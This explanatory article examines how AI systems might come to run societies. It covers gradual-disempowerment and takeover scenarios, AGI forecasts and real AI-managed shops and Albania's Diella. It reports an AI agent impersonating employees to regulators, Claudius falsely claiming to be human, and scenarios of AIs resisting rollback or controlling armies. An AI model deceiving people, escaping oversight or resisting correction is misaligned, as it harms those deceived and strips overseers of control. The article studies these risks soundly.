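# AI-run societies and the roles humans might keep

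## What it would mean for AI to run a society

An AI-run society is a hypothetical society in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems do most of the managing, trading, allocating and governing that people now do. Economists study the idea because it would change what human work is worth, and AI safety researchers study it because people might lose control of the institutions they live under. Besides taking over jobs, AI systems would make most of the decisions that any society has to make, such as who works on what and who gets housing.

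Buying a house with a mortgage currently takes decisions by many people. When a couple wants to buy a house, a real estate agent brings them together with the seller, a loan officer tells them what they might borrow, and an appraiser values the house. An underwriter, the bank employee who judges whether a loan is safe to make, reviews their pay stubs and credit records, usually with scoring software, and approves or rejects the loan. Other people the couple never meets are also involved. Managers decide how much the bank will lend this year, central bankers set an interest rate that influences the bank's own, regulators limit how risky its loans can get, and a judge would hear the case if the couple stopped paying. Whether the couple lives in that house depends on all these people's separate decisions, made under prices and rules that none of them set alone.

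Running a society requires coordination, which means deciding who does what and who gets what, through firms, markets, governments and custom. A hospital's shift schedule coordinates people, and so does the line outside a bakery.

### AI officeholders and AI intermediaries

In an AI-run society the couple might still get the house, perhaps at a better rate, but this could happen in two quite different ways.

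In one kind of AI-run society, institutions keep much the same structure, but AI systems hold the posts that people used to hold. An AI underwriter has the authority to grant or refuse a couple's home loan, and it answers to an AI branch manager. Another AI, at the regulator, decides whether the bank has lent too much. If the couple falls behind on the payments, an AI judge hears the case and orders them out.

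In the other picture, people still hold every post, but AI is the structure that people's dealings pass through. The couple tells an AI agent, a program that carries out a task of many steps on someone's behalf, that they want three bedrooms and a short commute. The agent searches the listings, negotiates with the seller's agent, and asks forty lenders' agents for terms. Each of them prices the loan in a second or two, and the couple signs. The bank has a human chief executive and the court has a human judge. Yet dealings between machines determined which houses the couple saw, whether they got a loan and at what rate, and also produced the sales figures on the chief executive's desk.

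The difference between AI that holds official posts and AI that acts as an intermediary matters most for what people could do if they disliked the result. A legislature can require judges to be human, and anyone can check by visiting a courtroom. That law would not affect AI intermediaries, which hold no post that a law could reserve for humans. The legislature would instead have to regulate millions of small acts of delegation, such as someone using an AI to find a cheaper loan. Delegation to intermediaries is also harder to reverse. A ministry that regrets its AI regulator can hire a person again, but a home buyer who gives up her AI agent while everyone else keeps theirs may find that the good houses have sold before she has read the listings.

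Actual arrangements would often fall between the two. An underwriter who signs three hundred AI-prepared decisions a day holds the post, but it is hard to say she makes the decisions.

AI intermediaries already exist on a small scale. *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reported that some companies, consumers and governments had begun that year to set up agents that compare insurance plans, contact suppliers and negotiate contracts, though the agents still made mistakes. In late November, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz described commerce through agents as rising rapidly in *AI #196*. Neither report includes a measurement of this activity, and comparing insurance plans is a much smaller task than deciding who gets a house.

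Most of the debate about giving AI real authority concerns systems more powerful than today's. Mowshowitz describes a dispute over "Handoverism", about whether people who build very powerful AIs could then avoid giving them power. Critics accuse the AI company Anthropic of planning on a handover; Mowshowitz thinks there is no plan. David Krueger, who heads Evitable, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI, thinks the handover is already under way. He told the Los Angeles Times that as AI automates more of the economy and society, "we are handing over more and more power to it." Researchers use the term "gradual disempowerment" for humans losing influence this way, as AI replaces them step by step without seizing power.

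### What AGI would add

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has many definitions. Here it means AI that can perform all economically useful tasks at least as well as people can. An AGI with a suitable robot body could, for example, approve a loan, inspect a roof and repair it.

AGI and an AI-run society need not arrive together. A program can match borrowers with lenders without being able to do other kinds of work, so AI could take over a good deal of coordination well before AGI. A country that had AGI could still keep people in its courts and ministries if enough of its citizens insisted.

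Discussions of how AGI would affect people's incomes often confuse wages with the labor share, the fraction of national income that goes to people for their work. Suppose a country has an income of 100 and its workers earn 60 of it, so the labor share is 60 percent. If income grows to 1,000 and the same workers earn 120, their wages have doubled but the labor share has fallen to 12 percent. A prediction that wages will rise and a prediction that the labor share will fall may therefore both be right.

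In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), the economist Philip Trammell distinguishes wages from the labor share, which is the fraction of total income paid to workers. He thinks the labor share will probably fall toward zero in the long run. On the most straightforward models, wages would rise, though he also thinks it possible that they fall to zero. Even if wages rose, a labor share near zero would mean that the owners of the machines receive nearly all the income, and Trammell worries that influence over the future would also be concentrated among them.

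Wages can rise in those models because of comparative advantage, which belongs to whoever gives up least by doing a task, even if someone else does it better. Suppose an AI can assess 100 loan applications or appraise 10 houses in an hour, while a person can assess one application or appraise one house. For each house appraised, the AI gives up ten applications and the person gives up one. More gets done if the person does the appraising, even though the AI is better at both jobs. This works as long as the AI is not better at every task by the same factor. Trammell compares the situation to Italy's. The rest of the world can do whatever Italians do, outnumbers them and earns far more in total, but Italians are paid more than they would be if they were the only people on earth.

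### Three reasons why work might remain for people

The economist Daniel Susskind gives three reasons why people would keep some tasks even if machines could do every useful task more productively. The first is comparative advantage, because leaving people idle may be wasteful. The second is preference, since some customers want a person precisely because they are human. A nervous first-time buyer, for example, may prefer to deal with a person. The third is moral duty, the belief that a human should make certain decisions, such as whether to evict a family, however well a machine would make them.

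These three reasons would leave people with different amounts of power. Someone who appraises houses because an AI's time is worth more elsewhere has a job, but only as much say in how the society runs as the machines' owners choose to give. A preference for human workers could keep many people employed in shops and consulting rooms without putting any of them in charge. Moral duty bears most directly on who judges and who governs, but it depends on people continuing to believe in it after the machines have become very capable.

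### How far off experts think it is

Forecasts of AGI differ by decades, partly because surveys define it differently. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in June 2026, uses a demanding definition: a commercial system that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of the human. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the institute's panel will agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a one-in-four chance by 2039. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate prediction, said 2047. Because the 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century, the experts' overall chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly 40 percent.

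There is some reason to think the panel expects AI progress to come later than it will. The panel also predicted the length of software task that an AI would be able to finish four times out of five by the end of 2026, measured by how long a human expert would need. The experts' median was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, in May, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

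AI Impacts, a research group that has polled AI researchers since 2016, asks when AI will be able to do every task, unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers. It also asks when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports that in the latest survey, published in September 2026, researchers gave even odds of the first by 2042 and of the second only by 2098. Taken literally, the 56-year gap makes little sense, since occupations consist of tasks. AI Impacts says the cause is unclear and that the wording of the questions may account for part of it.

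Because the gap is so large, neither date deserves much weight alone. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends a range instead, and pools both questions from the 2023 survey into a 20 percent chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80 percent chance by 2103. The trend toward earlier dates seems more solid than any single date. In the 2016 survey, the even-odds year for the question about tasks was 2061. The newest survey counted answers from 1,580 researchers, but they were given in December 2024, which is old for this field. About one in ten of those invited replied, and the survey's organizers think people at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented.

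People who work in AI tend to expect faster change than other workers do. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that over half of Anthropic's staff expect AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by 2030, compared with 5 percent of American workers. Anthropic's employees see the newest systems first, but they also work for a company that sells them, and AI may be unusually well suited to their jobs.

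The shortest forecasts usually concern something narrower than all work. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one of the group's forecasters gave a median forecast of mid-2028 for an "Automated Coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The group has since moved its forecasts earlier. Its November update, cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), is titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". An intelligence explosion is a runaway process in which AI speeds up the making of better AI. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under one half, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in that year as the baseline.

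Even if we correctly forecast when AGI will arrive, we would not know when AI would run a society. The forecasts concern what machines could do, and a machine may be able to do a job for years before anyone gives it the job. Price alone can cause the delay. Susskind mentions robots that fold laundry more productively than a person but cost too much to replace a cleaner. Under the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, an AI could count as AGI while costing several times as much as a human doing the same work.

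Whether AI comes to run a society depends on engineering and on whether people hand coordination over to it, either on purpose or through a long run of small conveniences. If they did, what would they keep for themselves, because they want a person there or think there ought to be one? And could such a society be good, with everybody having what they need and a life they would choose?

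## How AI could take over coordination without anyone deciding it should

A bank that replaces its underwriters with an AI is making a decision about underwriting, not deciding that AI should run the country's housing. The same is true of other banks that do so. Several writers have described how a long series of such decisions, each sensible for whoever makes it, could end in gradual disempowerment. They argue mostly from incentives and historical analogy, since no AI-run society exists to measure, so the main test of their accounts is whether each step would follow from the one before.

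### Three earlier scenarios

The blogger Scott Alexander sketched an early version in his 2016 Slate Star Codex post *Ascended Economy?*. He imagined a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor wants to improve the human race, the workers have families to support, the chief executive wants a yacht, and a mother buys one of the cars to take her child to soccer practice. Then the company replaces the inventor, the workers and the executive with software and robots, because each replacement raises profits. An investment fund that is itself an algorithm buys the shares. Eventually the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials between other companies of the same kind. This economy keeps growing and building mines and factories, but nobody benefits from it.

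Alexander had doubts about his own story. The first companies must have sold things to people, and later ones to those companies, so every chain of customers ought to lead back to a human, as should every chain of shareholders. He thought the link could break only by accident. One company might make mining robots out of steel while another used the robots to mine more steel, and the two could supply each other forever. Small errors could also add up. If a hundred layers of companies stand between a mine and the nearest consumer, and each serves the next slightly wrongly, the mine may end up serving no one. Alexander didn't know whether either could happen to a whole economy, and he expected superintelligence to arrive too abruptly for anyone to find out.

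In *What failure looks like* (2019), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a cause that doesn't depend on such an accident. He pointed out that goals people can measure quickly are much easier to pursue than goals they can't. For instance, residents want less crime, but a police department can count only the crimes that are reported. A system that learns by trial and error to lower that count might make crimes harder to report. Institutions already favor goals they can measure. Christiano argued that machine learning would increase the advantage of measurable goals because it can search through enormous numbers of strategies. Human discussion about what sort of future to build would then have less and less effect on what happened.

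A loss of control can be gradual for years and still end in force. In the second half of Christiano's story, training might also produce systems that try to expand their own influence, and a society that relied on them could suddenly break down. In the comments on *What failure looks like*, the researcher Carl Shulman complained that such wording led readers to overlook the end state, in which AIs control the armies. Christiano agreed that robot armies were an important part of the second half.

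*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, describes how competition could create a "production web" of automated companies. In this scenario, tech companies start selling software that can do a manager's job, including settling staff disputes. Businesses that use it close deals faster, and the others fall behind. The most automated ones, in fields like construction and utilities, begin to trade mainly with each other, until they can run without any outside input. People get plenty of cheap goods, which makes it hard to convince a court that anyone has been harmed. By the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on these companies for basic needs and can't shut them down. The companies eventually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

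Critch then retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks that automate to keep up. In the banking version, countries with loose rules boom, and stricter countries either loosen theirs or fall behind. Every version ends the same way. A "robust agent-agnostic process" is one that tends to run its course whichever people or machines carry out the steps. Critch's everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If someone stops to look in a shop window, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Repairing one AI system or shutting down one company might likewise achieve little, so Critch wants researchers to work on reducing the competitive pressure as well as on the AI systems themselves.

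### Why institutions serve people now

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that companies, governments and cultures serve people because they need them. A company needs workers and customers, a government needs taxpayers and soldiers, and a song needs someone to sing it. People also steer institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but Kulveit and colleagues think the institutions' need for people may matter more. This need is easy to miss because it has existed in every society so far.

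People could lose control of their institutions even if every AI system did exactly what its user asked. As AI becomes a better and cheaper worker, official, artist and companion, institutions would need people less. This would also weaken people's deliberate controls over institutions, since much of the force of those controls comes from institutions needing people. A strike can't stop a factory that has no workers, and a boycott has little effect if the boycotters have little money. Where institutions already reward something harmful, such as addictive entertainment, AI would produce it more effectively than people did. The loss of influence would spread from one institution to another until people could no longer influence outcomes or command resources, perhaps not even the resources they need to survive.

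The economy currently depends on people as both consumers and workers. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of US GDP, and for over a century about 60 percent of GDP has gone to pay for labor. People can reliably buy coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas are paid to supply it, with money that customers mostly earned by working. But an employer who can choose between a person and an AI has several reasons to pick the AI. Copying an AI takes some computing power, while training a person takes years. Minimum wages and social security contributions don't apply to AI. Rivals who have already automated can undercut anyone who hasn't. Young people who expect this may not learn the trade, which leaves employers with even fewer people to hire.

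If the labor share of income falls, people will probably also account for a smaller share of spending, and automated businesses will sell more of their output to each other. In the milder of two outcomes Kulveit and colleagues describe, "relative disempowerment", people may grow richer through investments or government payments but have less and less say in what the economy makes. In the severe one, "absolute disempowerment", AI operations bid up the price of land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to buy necessities. A coffee farm would then survive only if its crop earned more than a data center could on the same land.

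In the argument about culture, customs, beliefs and stories compete to spread, and so far they have needed people to spread them. A movement that ruins its followers usually runs out of them, which limits how harmful a lasting belief can be. AI systems that write, recommend and converse might keep a belief going without any human followers. Kulveit and colleagues offer the early case of Sydney, a volatile, sometimes hostile personality that surfaced in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the resulting text entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting can now bring out the same manner in models from other companies.

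This is thin evidence for a culture that no longer needs people, because people did much of the spreading and the harm was small. Still, the general point has persuaded some otherwise cautious readers. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, praises the observation that cultures have had to keep people productive, and therefore alive, but would no longer have to once AI did the work. *Memetic Capture* (2026) goes further and argues that the trouble starts in culture, because people get from it the values they use to govern everything else. It claims that social media algorithms have already shifted elections and eroded trust in institutions, but its only source for this is a work from 2014, which is too early to have measured most of these effects.

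Governments have needed people to pay taxes and to enforce their rule. Soldiers who come from the population may refuse to fire on it, and even a dictator has to keep enough guards loyal. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that this dependence pushed states to become more responsive. They also mention South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments needed educated citizens and democracy followed about two generations later. A government with autonomous weapons, AI surveillance and revenue from AI companies could depend much less on its people, as some governments with oil revenue already do. Elections might well continue, but politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing law means, and citizens might need an AI of their own to understand what they were voting about.

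### How one loss leads to another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the influence institutions have on each other can spread harm as well as correct it. Governments regulate markets and public opinion restrains governments, but the tobacco industry also spent decades using its money to influence both legislation and public attitudes. Most of the largest social networks belong to companies that have invested heavily in frontier AI. These companies have a reason to oppose limits on AI, and they own the platforms where much of the public would discuss those limits.

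Suppose automation eliminates most of a country's wages. Voters demand an income from the state, which taxes AI companies to pay for it. Everyone can eat, but people now depend on the government's payments, whereas it used to depend on their taxes. If they ask the government to protect them from manipulative AI content, they give it more say over what they read and hear. If they demand more direct democracy instead, whatever is shaping their opinions gains more influence over the state. Each of these remedies leaves people relying more on an institution that AI is also weakening, a pattern Kulveit and colleagues call shifting the burden.

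*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) recommends taxing AI through tokens, the small units of text that language models process, and urges governments to pass the tax before they lose their reasons to care about citizens. Acting early makes sense if people have more leverage now than they will later. Yet the tax would also help make AI a main source of public revenue, the condition under which the paper expects governments to neglect people. The tax would help only if the law outlasted the political pressure that produced it.

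*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) suggests that governments would keep rushing emergency relief to industries in visible collapse while people's economic role shrank too slowly to attract attention. This is a thirty-year projection, but it explains how a government could keep helping people and still fail to stop the decline.

### Handing over control on purpose

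In all these scenarios people lose control without meaning to, but in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, published between 1987 and 2012, they live happily without it. Superintelligent machines called Minds run the starships and the enormous artificial worlds where most citizens live. No one needs money or a job. The citizens know that the Minds manage things far better than they could, and most of them have no wish to run a habitat themselves. They still vote on some large matters, including whether to go to war, and people who dislike the result can leave.

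There is a serious argument for letting AI make more decisions. In *A gradual disempowerment reading list* (2026), Jason Collins recalls that researchers have known since Paul Meehl's work in 1954 that statistical prediction can beat human judgment in some fields. Collins has often argued for giving more decisions to AI and thinks we should take the benefits, though he can also see the process ending badly. If more patients lived when an AI allocated donor kidneys, more patients would die if a human committee stayed in charge, so careful, well-informed people could choose to hand over that decision.

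Matthew Barnett, commenting on Kulveit's forum post about the paper, asked whether a peaceful loss of human power might be good from an impartial ethical point of view. He noted that groups often lose relative power as economies grow, and that hardly anyone now regrets that the Industrial Revolution weakened the aristocracy. The comparison is reassuring only if AIs would treat people at least as well as industrial Britain treated its aristocrats. They kept their legal rights and most of them stayed rich, and the country's new leaders were human beings with the same needs. An impartial view would also have to count what the AIs gain, which matters only if they have interests of their own.

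Delegating decisions is different from being unable to take them back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the goals, the rules and who is in charge. It counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and have no realistic way to regain it. By that standard, the Culture is a borderline case. Its citizens can vote and leave, but the Minds could stop them from doing either. In *Excession* (1996), a group of Minds secretly engineers a war, and the humans cannot prevent it.

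Christiano thinks real delegation would become hard to undo for a similar reason. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he imagined people handing their work to 100 billion AI "employees". Nearly everyone doing anything in the world would then be an AI that didn't want the change rolled back, and together the AIs would be strong enough to prevent it. A generation that chose this knowingly would also be choosing for later generations. But choosing to delegate has one advantage over drifting into it, because someone has to propose it and people can reject the proposal. For example, a country could hold a referendum on letting AI run its hospitals and vote against it.

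### Could owners, voters or AI advisers stop it?

The most obvious objection is that people would still own the machines, but Kulveit and colleagues doubt that ownership would preserve their power. The profits of an automated battery company with human shareholders would go to humans however few of them work, and Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might do well this way for a time. They cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the Industrial Revolution. Their co-author David Duvenaud makes the same point in an interview with Robert Wiblin. Kings who once owned everything became figureheads, and the aristocrats mostly missed out on the new wealth even though they owned the land, had the political connections and could see what was happening.

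The analogy works better against some owners than others. Unlike the English landlords, who held the old source of wealth, someone with shares in AI companies would hold the new one. A family whose wealth is a house and two professional degrees looks much more like the landlords. Even the shareholders would need courts and police to enforce their claims, and in this scenario AI increasingly does the work of both. Christiano drew a related distinction when he listed "increasing my wealth on paper" as easy to measure and effective control over resources as hard to measure. The argument about capital therefore depends on whether property rights would hold once their owners had no other way to defend them.

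Voting raises much the same problem. *How to Count AIs* (2026) discusses legal companies for AI agents and the worry that these companies would come to control a large part of the economy. It answers that governments could tax the companies and concentrate the money on people who lose their jobs. AIs may not care about leisure, so taxing them might discourage less work than taxing people does. The paper otherwise relies on politics, on the grounds that humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI.

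People may well keep control on paper. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* describes a country that holds elections on schedule, but where representatives ratify what AI systems recommend because nobody can follow the reasoning well enough to contest it. Voters could still remove those representatives. Whether that changed anything else would depend on whether voters could tell what had gone wrong and whether the machines that carry out policy obeyed the new government. Trusting elections here means assuming that constitutional rules would still constrain the government even if the population could no longer put pressure on it by refusing to work, pay taxes or fight. Kulveit and colleagues assume that the rules mostly wouldn't. Past democracies can't show which assumption is right, because they all needed their people to do these things.

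If everyone had a capable and loyal AI adviser, it could perhaps help by explaining the legislation, noticing manipulation and warning its user that people were losing control. In the discussion under *What failure looks like*, Shulman argued that a halfway state would not last. People with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to make better-aligned AI and to undo damage such as the manipulation caused by maximizing Facebook clicks. If they had already lost the power to reverse things, they would go on to lose nearly all control. Shulman therefore expected one extreme or the other, although he could also imagine AI taking over some countries while people stayed in charge elsewhere.

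Loyal advisers would solve the problem if it came from ignorance or deception, but they would do less about a trap that everyone can see. An adviser may tell a shopkeeper that automation is reducing people's influence, and she may agree, but she will still go out of business if she is the only one on the street to refuse it. Mowshowitz therefore expects people to voluntarily grant AIs more and more power even if each AI is aligned to its user. To escape, the shopkeepers need an agreement with one another, which AI might help them reach. Kulveit and colleagues propose measures such as new tools for collective bargaining and AI delegates that represent people faithfully. They don't claim that these measures amount to a plan, and they say that nobody has a plausible one.

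An AI adviser can also weaken the person it serves. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines how people use language models, treats deference to an AI as harmful only when it leaves someone with a distorted picture of reality, value judgments that aren't really their own, or actions that go against their values. A voter who asks an AI about a bill may understand it better. But if the AI formed her opinion without her noticing, her vote would be a poor check on other AIs.

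Another objection concerns competition, which nearly every version of the story relies on. Competition favors productive companies, but it is less clear that it puts companies at a disadvantage for having human owners who set the goals. Critics of the production web have asked which decision would go wrong if each company's AI were loyal to its shareholders. A loyal AI chief executive could build factories as fast as its rivals and still pay out the proceeds when the shareholders asked. It could also warn the board if the whole industry were heading for disaster. Defenders answer that boards would tell their AI executives to stop checking in, because every meeting takes time. Each board might prefer that all companies kept the meetings, but a company that was the only one to keep them would fall behind its rivals.

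Much here depends on how far human oversight slows a company's growth. Imagine two automated companies of equal size, one of which grows by 20 percent a year with no human oversight. If oversight slows the other to 19.5 percent, it will be about a fifth smaller than its rival after fifty years, a difference that many owners might accept and a law could easily impose. If oversight slows it to 13 percent, it will be about a twentieth of its rival's size. None of these scenarios includes a measurement of the real effect, which probably varies. Approving a yearly investment plan should slow growth only a little, while approving every trade could stop nearly all of it.

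The cost of keeping humans involved also affects how long a rule requiring it would last. Kulveit and colleagues regard mandatory human oversight as a stopgap, because companies have more reason to evade a rule the more it costs them, and countries without the rule would gain on countries that have it. But this pressure may not begin right away. *Who's in Charge?* predicts that people will compete first against teams of humans and AI assistants, and only later against AIs working alone. As long as the teams outperform AIs working alone, a company loses nothing by keeping people involved, which might give governments time to agree on rules.

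Not everyone who takes these scenarios seriously expects catastrophe. In the 2019 discussion, Christiano said his median outcome was that people would solve alignment well enough to avoid it. In a 2024 statement that Kulveit and colleagues quote, Critch saw a 50 percent chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AGI in a way that led to extinction, with the handover most likely in the 2030s. Both are personal judgments rather than the output of a model. One reader of *Gradual Disempowerment* on the forum LessWrong wished the paper had included more concrete scenarios and more empirical claims, which would have made such estimates easier to debate.

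The scenarios also depend on AI continuing to improve. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes Kulveit and colleagues, along with the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's account of slowly accumulating AI risks, for taking uninterrupted progress for granted. Continued progress matters because the mechanism works by removing the need for people. If progress stopped while companies still needed human engineers and armies still needed human soldiers, those people would keep some leverage and could use it to take back decisions they regretted handing over. A pause would come too late if machines could already do nearly everything.

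## What AI systems already run, and how well

AI systems already manage a few small shops and renew some government licenses, and in Albania the prime minister introduced one as a member of his cabinet. Nearly all the evidence about how well these systems perform comes from the companies and governments behind the projects, or from journalists who visited them. Still, unlike a hypothetical scenario, this evidence shows where recent systems fail and how much authority people have given them.

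### Shops with an AI manager

In 2025 Anthropic opened a small shop, essentially a vending machine, in the lunchroom of its San Francisco office and put an AI in charge. Anthropic's partner was Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents by giving them real money and tools. The AI, called Claudius, was a version of the company's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In *Project Vend*, the programmer Simon Willison quotes part of its instructions, which were to make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers and included a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Claudius could search the web, keep notes, set prices and message customers through Slack, the office chat service.

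Claudius, an AI that ran a vending business in Anthropic's office, lost money. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), employees goaded it into selling products far below cost, especially tungsten cubes. It also claimed for a while to be a human in a blue blazer, and when employees objected that it had no body, it sent several emails to the company's security staff. It was better at finding suppliers, and quickly located two sellers of a Dutch specialty that employees had asked for. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius for the job, but thought most of its failures had clear fixes.

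A second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, went better. Claudius ran on newer models and had software to track customers, and a second AI supervised it as chief executive. Anthropic added another machine in San Francisco and opened others in New York and London. Anthropic reports that weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared as the phase went on. A second-hand summary, CalcSnippets' *Project Vend's Phase Two Is What Happens When You Let an AI*, reports that the business took in $408.75 on one good day, about twice its target, and that discounts fell by roughly 80 percent once the AI chief executive was in place. But the business was still tiny, having reached $2,649.20 of a $15,000 third-quarter target, according to the same summary. The Decoder adds that Claudius still made legal errors and that people could still manipulate it.

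It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from better models, because Anthropic kept changing the setup and says there was no clean break between the phases. Claudius set the prices and placed the orders, but people still did some of the managing. They redesigned the business when it went wrong, for example by putting a supervisor above Claudius after noticing that it was giving too much away.

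In April 2026, Andon Labs tried something larger when it opened Andon Market, a boutique in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district managed by an AI agent called Luna. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna had $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of turning a profit. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff. It also chooses the products and sets the prices, according to Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reports that human employees greeted customers and restocked shelves while Luna dealt with the suppliers.

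Besides the candles, Luna placed other large orders that the shop didn't need, and it got the employees' schedules wrong. It predicted a profit within three months, which Andon Labs' founders thought unlikely.

The company also opened a café in Stockholm that April. People make the coffee there, and an agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini, does nearly everything else. According to Fortune (2026), Andon Labs organizes these businesses under a lead agent that acts as chief executive and oversees other agents that handle purchasing, logistics and messages to customers. When the café needed a barista, the lead agent posted the job, screened résumés, interviewed people by phone and made the offers.

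In its first two weeks the café earned 44,000 Swedish kronor, about $4,659, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*, though "boomed" overstates the result. TBS Graduates' *AI manages Swedish café while humans still brew the coffee* puts sales at a little over $5,700 and says that less than $5,000 remained of a starting budget of more than $21,000. Much of the money had been spent on setup, so we can't tell from these figures whether the café would make or lose money in an ordinary month.

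Mona's mistakes are better documented than its finances. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' own account, in which Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. When the staff said they couldn't cook the eggs, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, until they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. Because fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, it also bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for the fresh sandwiches. The baristas eventually displayed its oddest purchases to customers on a "Hall of Shame" shelf.

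More seriously, PYMNTS also reports that Mona impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators. A barista can see at once that canned tomatoes don't belong in a fresh sandwich, but may never see what the manager writes to the city. Much of coordination is paperwork like this, where a mistake can go unnoticed until it has done harm. In Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026), a critic named Karakaya similarly warned that an AI's errors could hurt people and businesses if the organization around it wasn't set up to catch them.

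Luna and Mona have no legal standing, but they have some power, because an agent that picks among job applicants decides whether somebody gets work. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, says the businesses have no human decision-makers. This is true of their daily operation, but he and his co-founder, Axel Backlund, signed the lease on the San Francisco shop and gave Luna its instructions, and Fortune notes that the company built in protections for the workers. The founders are a bit like the human shareholders in the production web, except that the founders are watching closely and the sums are small.

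It is not yet clear how such a manager would do in an ordinary business. In Good Morning America's *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent*, Backlund said the aim is to learn how AI models behave in situations the founders expect to become common. A shop can serve that purpose while losing money. Both businesses also got a lot of press, and people who come to look at an AI-run café may buy a coffee. Andon Labs bills the café as a "controlled experiment", but to measure the effect of an AI manager it would need a similar café with a human manager.

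### Albania's AI minister

In January 2025, Albania's government launched Diella, a chatbot that helped people use e-Albania, the state's website for public services. That September, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as a member of his new cabinet. Reuters' *Albania names AI bot as minister to oversee procurement, fight corruption* (2025) reported that Diella would manage and award all public tenders, in which companies bid for government contracts.

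The role Rama first described would have given Diella a great deal of power. Eleven months later, the government had still not fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). Rama was by then describing a more modest role, in which Diella would eventually help monitor purchases and evaluate bids. DW found that the government had released no details of Diella's code, training data or the people supervising it, and some critics called it just a chatbot.

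Most of Diella's visible work is helping people get documents. Tv Klan's *Kryeministri Rama* reports that citizens have been able to request 19 services by speaking to it since the end of October 2026, and that Rama promised results within minutes. *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*, an Albanian report on a video message from the avatar, gives the government's own totals of more than 3 million interactions and 160,000 officially stamped documents since January 2025. That is roughly 240 documents a day, or one for every 19 interactions. The service is useful if the documents are right, but neither total shows how often a request failed or an official had to step in.

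In October 2026 Albania's Constitutional Court rejected a challenge by 39 opposition members of parliament to two presidential decrees that made the prime minister responsible for setting up and running a "virtual minister", Diella. The members argued that the decrees unlawfully created a new ministry. The court held that the decrees addressed one person and created no new powers, so it could not review them as general rules (Radio Nacional, *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin*, 2026). It described Diella as an AI platform with no legal personality and no capacity to act independently, and it found no sign in the decrees that anyone had appointed Diella to the Council of Ministers. According to *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”* (2026), the official who holds the legal power remains responsible for whatever the system does. Two judges dissented and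 would have struck the provisions down (*Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale*, 2026).

In law, Diella is software for which Albania's prime minister is responsible, not a minister. But if it ranked the bids and officials always approved its ranking, they would be much like the underwriter who signs three hundred AI-prepared decisions a day. Anyone who could adjust the criteria or the data behind the ranking would then have some control over public spending, and outsiders might never notice.

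Diella can't take bribes, but that is of limited help if the people who maintain it are corrupt, and this worry is more than theoretical. In December 2025 investigators took action against eight people in a corruption case, including the director and deputy director of AKSHI, the state agency that developed Diella, as Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025) reported. Prosecutors accuse senior AKSHI officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks. IntelliNews says that the contract for Diella was not among the suspect tenders and that, as of August 2026, prosecutors had indicted nobody.

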